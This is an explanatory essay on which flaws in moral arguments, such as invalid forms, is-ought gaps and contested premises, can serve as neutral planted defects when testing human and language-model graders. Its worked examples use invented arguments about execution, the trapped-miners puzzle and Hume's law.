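# Which defects count as uncontroversial flaws in a moral argument

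## What makes a flaw uncontroversial

An uncontroversial flaw in a moral argument is a defect that a competent grader must accept as a defect whatever their ethical view. An ethical view is any position on what is right or good, or on whether anything is, including utilitarianism, Catholic ethics and the view that all moral claims are false. A grader is a person or AI model that judges the quality of an argument, such as a tutor marking philosophy essays or a language model scoring them. The usual candidates for such flaws include a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, a key word that changes meaning partway through, and an incorrect statistic.

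People who test graders of moral arguments need the notion of an uncontroversial flaw because ethics has no agreed answer key. A tester can check a model's marking of arithmetic against the right answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and finds that 52 of them similarly scored the models' judgments against a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd-workers or experts. The three object that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain complexity. Researchers can still combine a crowd's answers, but different methods give different results, and nothing in the answers shows which method is right. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar would prefer researchers to evaluate the reasons a model gives. Of the papers surveyed, 27 tried to, nearly all by asking people to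 assess the reasoning, which leaves open how good those people are at assessing it.

A grader's consistency does not show that its judgments are correct. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model that wrote competing moral arguments from an assigned ethical framework, judged them in pairs, and was trained further with its own verdicts as the reward. The paper concludes that training can make such a judge more consistent without improving its moral judgment.

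Without an answer key for moral questions, a tester can still test graders by planting a defect in an argument and counting how often they report it. The tester needs to know where the defect is, but not whether abortion or eating meat is wrong. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is based on a related idea, that on philosophical questions arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions. In one of its tests, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed, after hours of discussion, on how strong the critique was. This was a single critique, but planting flaws works only if such agreement is possible.

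Whether the test measures a grader's ability to find flaws depends on which defects the tester plants. Suppose the tester writes an argument that assumes a fetus is a person, and counts that assumption as the flaw. A grader who opposes abortion will accept the assumption and lose a mark because of their moral view, not because they overlooked anything. The assumption is a contested moral premise, meaning a moral claim that some informed people accept and others reject because their ethical views differ.

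### Arguments, good and bad

An argument is a set of premises that someone offers in support of a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* takes a moral example from a 2008 newspaper piece on embryo research. The argument's premises are that fetuses are being aborted anyway and that scientists could save lives with embryos that otherwise go in the garbage. Its conclusion is that the conservative opposition to the research is shortsighted and stubborn.

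An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. A valid argument can still have false premises and a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives the example of inferring "all humans are mortal" from "all humans are living beings" and "all living beings are mortal".

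Many decent arguments are not valid. "You promised to drive Ana to the hospital, and nothing urgent has come up, so you ought to drive her" leaves a logical gap (Ana may have found another lift), yet most people would act on it. For such cases the logicians Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed a different ideal, the cogent argument, whose premises are acceptable, relevant and together sufficient for the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, they define acceptability relative to the argument's intended audience. This makes cogency awkward as a neutral standard in ethics, which matters for recent attempts to have AI models score moral arguments for it. Two audiences may disagree about whether a premise about the sanctity of life is acceptable, so the same argument can be cogent for only one of them. Sufficiency is a further difficulty because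 inductive arguments, whose premises only make the conclusion likelier, have no agreed formal method of evaluation, whereas deductive arguments can be judged by validity, according to Open Education Alberta's *Validity and Soundness*, a chapter of a logic textbook.

In everyday speech, "fallacy" often means a false popular belief, such as the belief that lightning never strikes the same place twice. Scholars of the subject mostly prefer what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the argument conception. The encyclopedia's working definition of a fallacy is "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". One stock example is that death is the end of life and the end of life is happiness, so to die is to be happy. "End" means the point where life stops in the first claim and life's purpose in the second.

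The textbook list of fallacies is a poor guide to which flaws a tester should plant. The same encyclopedia entry describes the list as a "hodgepodge" that grew over centuries, with no single idea of good argument behind it, and several items on it have legitimate uses. For example, attacking a person's character is irrelevant when the question is whether their plan for the wetlands would work, but relevant when a court has only that person's word for what happened. A passage can therefore fit a label such as *ad hominem* without containing a defect, and a grader who declines to report one may be right.

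A flaw in an argument is also different from a false conclusion. The toaster argument reaches a false conclusion through a valid step, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that nobody can reject a conclusion just by finding a flaw in one argument for it. People easily forget this in ethics. Pointing out a bad step in a case against execution does not support execution, and a test of graders should not treat it as support.

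### Hits and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that a grader reports. If a tester plants a flaw in 40 arguments and the grader reports it in 30, the rate is 75 percent. A grader who reports the flaw in every argument would score 100 percent, so the tester also needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of arguments without the flaw in which the grader reports it. If the grader reports the flaw in 10 of 40 arguments that lack it, the false alarm rate is 25 percent.

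Tests with planted errors often don't measure false positives. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports a benchmark of 100 errors in psychology papers, ten per paper, and acknowledges this limitation. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of computer hardware designs, shows how much the omission can hide. The models rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs. The paper recommends that anyone using such reviewers measure false rejection explicitly, because it is the failure most likely to make a reviewer unusable.

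A grader can reject a flawed argument without having found its flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on overseeing AI systems has mostly examined whether judges rightly accept or reject a solution, and far less whether they find the real problem when they reject one. The problem is worse with moral arguments, because a grader who detests the conclusion will mark the argument down whether or not it is flawed. If the tester counts low marks as detections, that grader will seem to have found the flaw. So the grader has to name the defect and say where it is.

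### Three standards

In the opening definition, a competent grader "must accept" the defect. This phrase can mean at least three things. It may mean that anyone who denies the defect has given up arguing (call this indispensability). It may mean that every ethical view has its own reason to count it as a defect (convergence). Or it may mean only that competent readers in fact agree about it (agreement).

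Invalidity is a natural example of a flaw that is uncontroversial because people can't reason without the standard it violates. Suppose someone argues that all cruel acts cause pain, surgery causes pain, and so surgery is cruel. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with this argument can't resist the reply that all kind acts affect other people, surgery affects other people, and so surgery is kind. The two arguments have the same form, as does the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's proof that the Earth is a basketball, since both are round. A person who accepts the form can reach nearly any conclusion, and so can their opponent, so the premises no longer favor one conclusion over another. Philosophers do have trouble justifying deduction to a determined skeptic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open problem whether deduction can have a foundation that does not already presuppose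 it. But a grader who abandons deduction for that reason has little basis left for disputing a mark.

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the founders of pragma-dialectics, interpret indispensability very broadly. They set out ten rules for a critical discussion and count every breach as a fallacy, and supporters of the approach believe that rational arguers would accept the rules. Some of the rules are close to logic, such as the requirement of clear and unambiguous wording. Others govern conduct. For example, neither party may prevent the other from expressing a view or declare a standpoint sacrosanct. Someone who believes a divine command is beyond question will reject the ban on sacrosanct standpoints on ethical grounds, but may still argue well about what the command implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the rules make the theory "more like a moral code than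 a set of logical principles". This is a serious drawback for the tester's purpose, and it suggests that only a small core of defects meets the standard of indispensability.

More defects count as uncontroversial if the test is whether different moral theories agree that they are flaws. A false factual claim breaks no rule of inference, and someone who argues from a false premise is still arguing. But a utilitarian wants the figures right because they change the sum of harms and benefits. A Kantian has to know what an act is before asking whether it uses someone merely as a means, and a believer in divine commands has to know whether the case falls under the command. They reach the same verdict for different reasons, much as in what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

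Moral skeptics also accept statistics, but they would disagree with the tester about which arguments are sound. If all moral claims are false, every argument with a moral premise is unsound, including those the tester considers flawless. A skeptical grader asked to report unsoundness would therefore report it on every item, and no fact or rule of logic would show that the grader was wrong. The tester can avoid this problem by asking about specific defects, such as a step that does not follow, which a skeptic can recognize as well as anyone.

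Agreement is the only one of the three standards that a tester can measure directly, by checking how closely independent graders' judgments match (inter-rater agreement), but it is also the least trustworthy. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes an experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues in which participants judged invalid syllogisms to be valid about 90 percent of the time when the conclusion was believable. A majority vote would have passed those arguments. Almost every reader may also reject a moral premise that a minority view accepts. People who hold that view can go on arguing without counting the premise as a defect, so readers can widely agree on a flaw that fails the standards of indispensability and convergence.

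Since the definition concerns what a grader must accept, a defect has to qualify through indispensability or convergence. Agreement among readers is better used to check the tester's work. If many competent readers still deny an alleged defect when it is marked in the passage in front of them, the tester has probably misclassified something or written an ambiguous argument. Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of disagreements their raters could not easily resolve.

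### Two arguments about execution

A pair of short arguments, both invented for illustration, makes the distinctions easier to apply. The case against execution runs:

1. The state ought not to use a punishment that sometimes kills innocent people when an available alternative protects the public equally well.
2. Execution sometimes kills innocent people.
3. Life imprisonment is an available alternative that protects the public equally well.
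4. So the state ought not to execute.

And the case for it:

1. The state ought to use a punishment that saves innocent lives when no available alternative saves as many.
2. Execution saves innocent lives, and no available alternative saves as many.
3. So the state ought to execute.

Both arguments are valid because of the form they share. Each starts with a general rule of the form "for any punishment *x*, if *x* meets certain conditions, then the state ought (or ought not) to use *x*". The factual premises are that execution meets those conditions, and the conclusion applies the rule to execution. Nobody can consistently accept the premises of either argument and reject its conclusion. But the conclusions are opposed, so at most one of the arguments is sound, unless the state can be obliged both to execute and not to execute.

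Much of the disagreement is factual. If "protects the public equally well" means that life imprisonment saves as many innocent lives as execution, then the third premise of the case against execution and the second premise of the case for it cannot both be true. Which one is false depends on whether execution deters murder better than prison does, and the evidence on that is disputed.

The opening rules are contested moral premises. A retributivist, who thinks that punishment should give offenders what they deserve, can reject the rule in the case against the death penalty, because if some murderers deserve death, equal protection of the public does not settle the matter. Someone who holds that the state may never deliberately kill a prisoner will reject the rule in the case for it, however many lives are at stake. The two rules do not conflict, so a reader who judges punishments by the lives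 they save could accept both. For that reader, the dispute is only about deterrence.

None of this gives the tester an uncontroversial flaw, because a grader who reports that the opening rule is mistaken, in either argument, has taken a side on punishment. But the pair is a clean starting point for mirrored arguments, which are two arguments for opposite conclusions that carry the same flaw. Deleting the opening rule from both, for instance, leaves two arguments that go from facts about execution to what the state ought to do, with no moral premise in between.

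Testers plant the flaw on both sides because graders' politics can affect which flaws they notice. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, asked 924 Americans and other visitors to a research website to judge whether the conclusions of sixteen political syllogisms followed from their premises. Liberals were better at spotting invalid arguments for conservative conclusions, and conservatives at spotting invalid arguments for liberal ones. Language models can also be biased toward conclusions that seem plausible, though the size of the bias varies widely between models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), the small model Llama 3.2 3B was right on 82 percent of syllogisms when logic and intuition agreed and 35 percent when they conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 and 99 percent. A tester who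 planted flaws only in arguments against execution would credit supporters of execution with a skill they might not show when the flawed argument was on their own side.

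## Formal invalidity and the trapped miners

Invalidity has the best claim to be an uncontroversial flaw, and logicians have names for several invalid forms that a tester could plant. The form of an argument is the pattern that remains when letters replace its particular claims. A form is invalid if at least one argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion. This moral argument has an invalid form:

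1. If animals have the same rights as people, then it is wrong to beat a dog for fun.
2. It is wrong to beat a dog for fun.
3. So animals have the same rights as people.

The form is "if P, then Q; Q; so P". Logicians call it affirming the consequent, because the second premise affirms the part of the conditional after "then". For example, if Paris is in Spain, then Paris is in Europe; Paris is in Europe; so Paris is in Spain. Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so having this form does not make an argument good. Likewise, beating a dog may be wrong just because it hurts the dog, and that does not give dogs a right to a fair trial.

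### Graders who deny moral truth

The parallel argument relies on defining validity in terms of truth, and some philosophers deny that moral claims are true. Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, hold that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts, so no moral claim is true. Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes. In the simplest version, saying "beating dogs is wrong" is little more than booing the beating of dogs.

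Error theorists can accept that the dog argument is invalid. An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were, and people can judge that even when they reject the claims involved. An atheist can see that "if God exists, the world is orderly; the world is orderly; so God exists" is invalid.

Expressivists have more to explain because of the Frege–Geach problem. Peter Geach, drawing on the logician Gottlob Frege, raised it in the 1960s with this argument: If tormenting the cat is bad, then getting your little brother to torment it is bad. Tormenting the cat is bad. So getting your little brother to torment it is bad. The argument is plainly valid. But a person who asserts only the first premise expresses no disapproval of tormenting the cat, and may think it harmless. If the words "tormenting the cat is bad" get their meaning from the disapproval they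 express, they seem to mean one thing after "if" and another on their own, so the argument would rely on an ambiguity.

Simon Blackburn, Allan Gibbard and other expressivists have tried to explain the validity of such arguments by saying that anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion has clashing attitudes. Philosophers still dispute whether any of these explanations works, but the tester does not have to wait for the outcome. If expressivists cannot solve the Frege–Geach problem, they may not be entitled to call good moral arguments valid, but bad ones would not become valid. A person can accept both premises of the dog argument and deny that animals have the same rights as people without any clash of attitudes.

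### Ten miners in two shafts

A harder problem for moral logic comes from combining "if" with "ought". In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss a case from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers do not know which, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live. If they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and one miner drowns.

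The expected number of survivors is the number in each outcome weighted by its probability. If the two shafts are equally likely, the figures are these:

| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

More generally, if the probability that the miners are in A is *p*, blocking A saves 10*p* miners on average, which is more than nine only when *p* is above 0.9. So the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane expect most reasonable deontological and virtue theories to agree with consequentialism on this verdict, though they allow that some extreme views might not.

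The rescuers might also reason like this:

1. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.
2. If they are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If they are in B, we ought to block B.
4. So either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.

The derivation uses only elementary logic. Suppose the miners are in A. Modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", gives "we ought to block A", and so "we ought to block A or we ought to block B". If they are in B instead, the same rule gives "we ought to block B", and so the same either-or claim. Since the miners are in one shaft or the other, the claim holds. Yet neither half of it seems true, because blocking either shaft risks nine lives that the rescuers could be certain of saving, for an even chance of saving one more.

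A shorter version of the puzzle has an even stranger conclusion. The rescuers ought to block neither shaft, so it is not the case that they ought to block A. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. So the miners are not in A. But as Kolodny and MacFarlane observe, nobody can find out where the miners are by reflecting on a moral predicament.

One response to the puzzle is that "ought" is ambiguous, but each version of this response faces an objection. If what we ought to do is whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown, then it is false that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, since blocking the right one would be better. But the rescuers already know that leaving both open is not the best option in that sense, and they should do it anyway. If what we ought to do is whatever is best given what we know, then at least one of the conditionals is false,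 because the miners can be in A without the rescuers knowing it. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this second reading makes nonsense of advice. An adviser who knows that the miners are in A will tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A", and is disagreeing with them, not reporting on their evidence. Giving "ought" both senses does not help either, because the adviser and the rescuers would then mean different things by "ought" and would not be disagreeing.

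Another reply is that "ought" has wide scope, so it governs the whole conditional. "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A" then means "it ought to be that, if the miners are in A, we block A". This conditional and the fact that the miners are in A don't together entail that we ought to block A, so the derivation fails. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer with a stronger derivation. On the standard treatment, what ought to be the case is whatever is true in all the best situations that our information leaves open. The miners are in A or B in each of these situations. The wide-scope conditionals imply that we block A in those where the miners are in A, and block B in those where they are in B. We therefore block one shaft in all the best situations, which again leads to the wrong conclusion that we ought to block one.

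Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution makes "ought" depend on a body of information, which they represent as the set of situations that the information leaves open. For the rescuers, the set includes situations with the miners in A and others with the miners in B, and relative to that set the best choice is to block neither shaft. In the conditional "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A", the "if" part temporarily removes the situations with the miners in B. Relative to what remains, blocking A is best, so the conditional is true. Suppose the miners are in fact in A. The conditional and its "if" part are then both true, but "we ought to block A" is still false relative to what the rescuers know. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens is invalid for the "if" of ordinary English.

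Most everyday uses of modus ponens are still safe. The rule is safe when the reasoner knows the "if" part rather than merely supposes it, because the reasoner's information then already rules out every situation in which that part is false. It is also safe when the "then" part does not depend on anyone's information. Suppose that the miners have a jackhammer if they are in A and a blowtorch if they are in B. It follows that they have a jackhammer or a blowtorch, whatever the rescuers know.

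Few philosophers give up modus ponens easily. R. M. Hare, who took moral judgments to be prescriptions, counted it as part of the meaning of "if". In *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, Willer argues that the puzzle can be solved without giving up the rule. Charlow (2013), in *What we know and what to do*, calls its rejection "orthogonal to the puzzle itself". In a later paper, *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, Charlow reports a fairly broad consensus that the right understanding of logical consequence avoids the challenge. For example, an argument can be defined as valid if any information that settles its premises also settles its conclusion. Modus ponens is valid by this definition. The faulty step is the reasoning by cases, because the rescuers' information settles that the miners are in A or B without settling which. But Charlow then offers a new counterexample to modus ponens,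 and the original challenge still influences research. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, starts from the two features that Kolodny and MacFarlane ask a theory to explain: the dependence of "ought" on information and the failure of modus ponens.

Moral arguments about real cases can easily have the same structure. Suppose someone argues that a prisoner is either guilty or innocent, that we ought to punish him if he is guilty and free him if he is innocent, and therefore that either we ought to punish him or we ought to free him. Before the trial, perhaps we ought to do neither. A tester who plants this as an invalid argument will mark down a grader who thinks it is valid but has a false premise, while using it as a flawless argument will record a false alarm against a grader who sides with Kolodny and MacFarlane. Both graders' positions are respectable in the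 philosophy of language, so the argument is unsuitable for either use.

### Proving that an argument is invalid

Even without "ought", the tester has to show that the planted argument is invalid. The logician Gerald Massey argued in 1975 that this is much harder than showing validity, a claim known as the asymmetry thesis. Finding one valid form of an argument proves it valid, but finding an invalid form does not prove it invalid, because the argument may also have a valid form. The only exception Massey allowed was an argument whose premises are in fact true and whose conclusion is false. This exception is little use for moral conclusions, since graders disagree about which of them are false.

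In *Are there valid instances of the fallacy of affirmation of the consequent?*, García discusses an example from Massey: if God created something, then God created everything; God created everything; so God created something. The argument affirms the consequent, but the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, as long as anything exists. García replies that because the first premise is superfluous, the argument is not a genuine case of the fallacy. That may be right about the word "fallacy", but a careless tester could still plant such an argument as a flaw. "If some lies are wrong, all lies are wrong; all lies are wrong; so some lies are wrong" fits the textbook pattern for affirming the consequent, but a grader would be correct to find nothing invalid in it.

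Trudy Govier (1987), in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, grants Massey that no purely formal method proves invalidity, but denies that this makes invalidity unprovable. Someone has to judge which formal version captures the connection the argument relies on, and people who understand an argument can often do that. Once they have, the argument's invalidity in that version counts against it. Govier takes an example from Rolf George, a verse in the Gospel of John. Jesus tells his listeners that anyone who is of God hears God's words, and that they therefore do not hear those words, since they are not of God. The word "therefore" marks "they do not hear" as the conclusion, so the argument denies the antecedent, reasoning from "if P, then Q" and "not P" to "not Q". If the conclusion were instead read as "they are not of God", the argument would be valid.

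Govier's reply relies on interpretation, which can also rescue an argument that looks invalid. Suppose someone argues that if there is going to be a fall election, there will be a lot of government propaganda in the spring, and there has been a lot this spring, so there will be a fall election. Read as a deduction, this affirms the consequent. Govier finds it more charitable to read it as an inference to an explanation, since a coming election would explain the propaganda. So a tester who plants this fallacy in an argument should choose a case in which the conclusion would not explain the evidence.

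Ralph Johnson attacks Massey's further claim that there can be no theory of fallacies without a theory of invalidity. Massey assumed that a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not. In a paper reprinted in *The Rise of Informal Logic* (1996), Johnson proposes that a fallacy is a frequent pattern of argument that violates the requirements of good argumentation, whether or not it is invalid. He tests this on one of Massey's examples, an argument that someone did not do a thing because nobody has proved that they did. As it stands, the argument is invalid. If we add the hidden premise that people have not done what nobody has proved they did, the argument becomes valid, but the new premise is false. Either way, the criticism is that the person may have done it and the evidence may have been destroyed. A tester's scoring key should therefore accept either invalidity or a false premise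 as a description of the flaw.

Neither reply gives the tester a routine for proving invalidity, but Krabbe's *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?* presents one that usually works. The tester describes a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The situation need not be actual, so Krabbe thinks Massey's exception is too narrow. "It is raining, so we won't go out" is invalid because people can go out in the rain, even if nobody is doing so now.

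The method is less secure when the argument contains moral claims. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, points out that an argument that affirms the consequent is still valid if its conclusion is logically true or one of its premises is logically false, because no situation could make all the premises true and the conclusion false. Moral claims are rarely logically true or false, but some philosophers believe that basic moral truths hold in every possible situation, and an error theorist could believe that moral claims are false in every possible situation. If validity is defined with that broad sense of "possible", either could refuse to call the dog argument invalid. They can still agree that its form is invalid, but the tester avoids this dispute by putting the flaw in a step that contains no moral claims.

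### A safe flaw in both execution arguments

A tester can safely plant affirming the consequent or denying the antecedent in a factual step, provided that the step doesn't also have a valid form and the tester can describe a counterexample. The same is true of the form of the surgery argument, which concludes that one thing is a case of another because the two share a property. The tester should keep "must" and "might" out of the step as well as "ought", because Kolodny and MacFarlane construct a similar puzzle with "must" and "might". If the butler did it, the murder must have happened in the morning, and if the nephew did it, the murder must have happened in the evening. A detective who knows only that one of them did it cannot conclude that either it must have happened in the morning or it must have happened in the evening.

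The case against execution includes the premise that life imprisonment protects the public as well as execution does. The tester can replace the bare assertion with this argument for it:

1. If life imprisonment protects the public as well as execution does, then it keeps convicted murderers away from the public.
2. Life imprisonment keeps convicted murderers away from the public.
3. So life imprisonment protects the public as well as execution does.

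The case for execution relies on the premise that execution saves innocent lives and no available alternative saves as many. Its new support is:

1. If execution saves more innocent lives than any available alternative, then it stops the people executed from killing again.
2. Execution stops the people executed from killing again.
3. So execution saves more innocent lives than any available alternative.

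Both steps affirm the consequent, and graders on either side can accept their premises. For a counterexample, suppose the threat of execution deters some would-be murderers whom the threat of prison does not. Life imprisonment still keeps convicted murderers away from the public, but it protects the public less well than execution does. Or suppose execution deters nobody whom prison does not, and no prisoner serving life ever kills again. The people executed still cannot kill, but execution saves no more lives than prison does. The steps also fail as inferences to an explanation, because prison walls and death have these effects whichever punishment deters better.

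The opening moral rules stay in place, so the flaw is separate from any gap between facts and what the state ought to do. But each rule, spelled out in full, combines "if" with "ought", so even the unflawed arguments are not quite valid by Kolodny and MacFarlane's strict definition. The tester can remove this reason for wrongly flagging them by telling graders to treat the stated premises as known, since Kolodny and MacFarlane accept modus ponens under that condition.

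The graders then need a precise question, such as whether any conclusion in the passage, including an intermediate one, could be false even if the premises stated for it are true. A grader who points to the intermediate conclusion about prison or execution has found the flaw. So has a grader who says the argument relies on an unstated premise, that whatever keeps convicted murderers away from the public protects the public as well as execution does.

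## Missing moral premises and the step from is to ought

Without its opening moral rule, the case for execution comes down to this:

1. Execution saves innocent lives, and no available alternative saves as many.
2. So the state ought to execute.

A tester might plant this gap as an uncontroversial flaw, since the premise is about facts and the conclusion is about what the state ought to do. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that writers on morality start with claims about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then suddenly use "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. He wanted to know how the new relation these words express "can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Later philosophers turned this complaint into Hume's law, the thesis that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion.

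Many philosophers reject Hume's law. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell lists nearly twenty who have defended some form of it and more than a dozen who have rejected some form. Elizabeth Anscombe and Arthur Prior are on both lists. So a grader who sees nothing wrong with a step from "is" to "ought" may be agreeing with respected philosophers. But the best-known counterexamples to the law are peculiar arguments, and it is not obvious that they help the argument about execution.

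### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Mark Nelson published one of these counterexamples in 1995, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline".
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. If Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, then it is true that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and so he ought to marry her. Yet neither premise looks moral. The first is about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the second is about her reliability.

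The dispute is over the second premise. Someone can assert it without knowing what Aunt Dahlia thinks about marriage, which makes it seem factual. But given what she thinks, it can't be true unless Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Toomas Karmo discussed a similar argument in 1988, about a man called Alfie who says that everyone ought to be sincere and whose every statement is true. Nelson notes in *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* (2007) that Karmo credits the Alfie argument to Danny Mond, and that the 1995 argument was developed independently.

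*Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (Maitzen 1998) sets out and attacks Karmo's answer, which is that "everything Alfie says is true" is a moral claim in some circumstances and not in others. It is not a moral claim if Alfie only ever talks about the weather, but if he has said anything moral, anyone who accepts it takes on a moral commitment, knowingly or not.

Karmo makes this precise with the idea of an ethical standard, which assigns "true" or "false" to every plainly moral sentence. A sentence is ethical, given the facts, if it is true by one standard and false by another. Suppose a sound argument has an ethical conclusion. Its premises and conclusion are all true by the correct standard, whatever that is, but the conclusion is false by some other standard. Since the premises entail the conclusion, at least one premise must also be false by that other standard, which makes that premise ethical.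 So no sound argument reaches an ethical conclusion from only non-ethical premises. In Nelson's argument, the ethical premise is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.

Maitzen objects that Karmo's definition sorts some sentences wrongly. "Capital punishment is morally wrong, and Montreal is south of New York" is false by every ethical standard because Montreal is north of New York, so the definition makes it non-ethical. But anyone who asserts it condemns capital punishment. Maitzen also offers a counterexample to Karmo's conclusion: some ethical sentences are true; either no ethical sentence is true, or torturing babies just for fun is wrong; so torturing babies just for fun is wrong. This argument is valid, and Maitzen argues that neither premise is ethical. The first is about ethics but does not call anything right or wrong. The second would be true if no ethical sentence were true,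 and in that case it could not itself be an ethical sentence.

Even if Maitzen is right about the classification, it is hard to see how the argument could give anyone a reason to condemn torturing babies. A person who accepts the first premise has no reason to believe the second unless they already think such torture is wrong. *Is/Ought Fallacy* (2018) describes a general view of this kind, that the problem with such inferences is epistemological. They may be valid, but in real life nobody would be warranted in believing the crucial premise. To know that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, a person would ordinarily already have to know whether she is right about Bertie.

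### Prior's dilemma

Prior had challenged Hume's law in 1960 with nothing but elementary logic. Charles Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Russell's book of the same name, presents the challenge as a pair of arguments. The first is:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The second is:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
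2. Either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
3. So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. An either-or sentence is true whenever one of its halves is, and if the sentence is true but one half is false, the other half must be true. Hume's law seems to be false whether or not the either-or sentence about tea and New Zealanders is a moral claim. If it is, the first argument gets a moral conclusion from a factual premise. If it isn't, the second argument gets one from two factual premises.

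Pigden replied in 1989 that the moral half of the sentence makes no difference to the validity of the first argument, which stays valid if we replace "every New Zealander ought to be shot" with "every New Zealander is a hedgehog". Pigden calls such an occurrence vacuous, and proves that a non-logical word can't occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it also occurs in the premises. In the second argument, we can't change the moral half of the premise and still reach the same conclusion, so that premise is a moral one.

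This reply applies to other subjects as well as morality. Pigden also holds, as Russell reports, that "conclusions concerning hedgehogs cannot be logically derived from hedgehog-free premises". In a response to Pigden, Maitzen quotes Nelson, who remarks that few people would suppose that logic alone puts a barrier between the psychological and the humorous, and asks why it should put one between the descriptive and the moral. Pigden can answer that logic puts a barrier between any two subjects, including the psychological and the humorous.

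The weakness of Pigden's proof is that it does not cover logical words, and many logicians count "ought" and "permissible" among them. They accept inferences such as "this happens necessarily, so it is permissible", where "permissible" appears only in the conclusion and replacing it with another word can make the inference invalid. Pigden has to deny that such inferences belong to logic. Gerhard Schurz instead treats "ought" as a logical word and replaces whatever comes after it. For example, Prior's first argument stays valid if its conclusion says that New Zealanders ought to be praised instead of shot.

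Russell's approach starts from the observation that Prior's trick works even against claims that hardly anyone doubts, such as the claim that premises about the past don't entail anything about the future. "Moore was an Apostle" (a member of a Cambridge discussion society) entails "either Moore was an Apostle or there will be a climate catastrophe". The sensible response is to state the barrier more carefully, and Russell does this for several barriers at once, including Hume's law. Russell's logic, like the standard treatment of "ought" in the miners puzzle, ties what ought to be so to a set of ideal situations. Russell keeps the facts fixed and changes which situations count as ideal. A sentence is normative if such a change can turn it from true to false. Russell proves that premises that no such change can make false entail a normative conclusion only if their truth guarantees that the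 conclusion also stays true under every such change.

Prior's first argument falls under this exception. If tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or sentence is true regardless of which situations are ideal. The second argument isn't a counterexample because its premises, taken together, are normative. When tea-drinking is not common, both premises can be true only if New Zealanders get shot in the ideal situations.

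The exception also covers a more ordinary inference that George Mavrodes raised in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "the state cannot prevent every wrongful conviction" entails that it is not the case that the state ought to prevent every one. A tester should not plant this inference as a gap, because many competent graders will agree with Russell that it is valid.

Graders can accept the careful versions of Hume's law without being moral skeptics. Pigden points out that claims about the future can't be deduced from the past but are still true or false, and the same is true of moral claims. The law is also compatible with the view that the facts about an act settle whether it is wrong. A principle linking those facts to that verdict may be true, even necessarily true, but it is not a truth of logic.

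Pigden (2026) extends the defense to Nelson's argument. If calling "Bertie ought to marry Madeline" true amounts to saying that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, then the premises use the word "ought" as well as mention it, and the conclusion contains nothing new. But if someone can call a quoted sentence true without settling what it means, the argument is invalid, and the premise needed to make it valid contains a non-vacuous "ought".

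### A model that blamed the wrong premise

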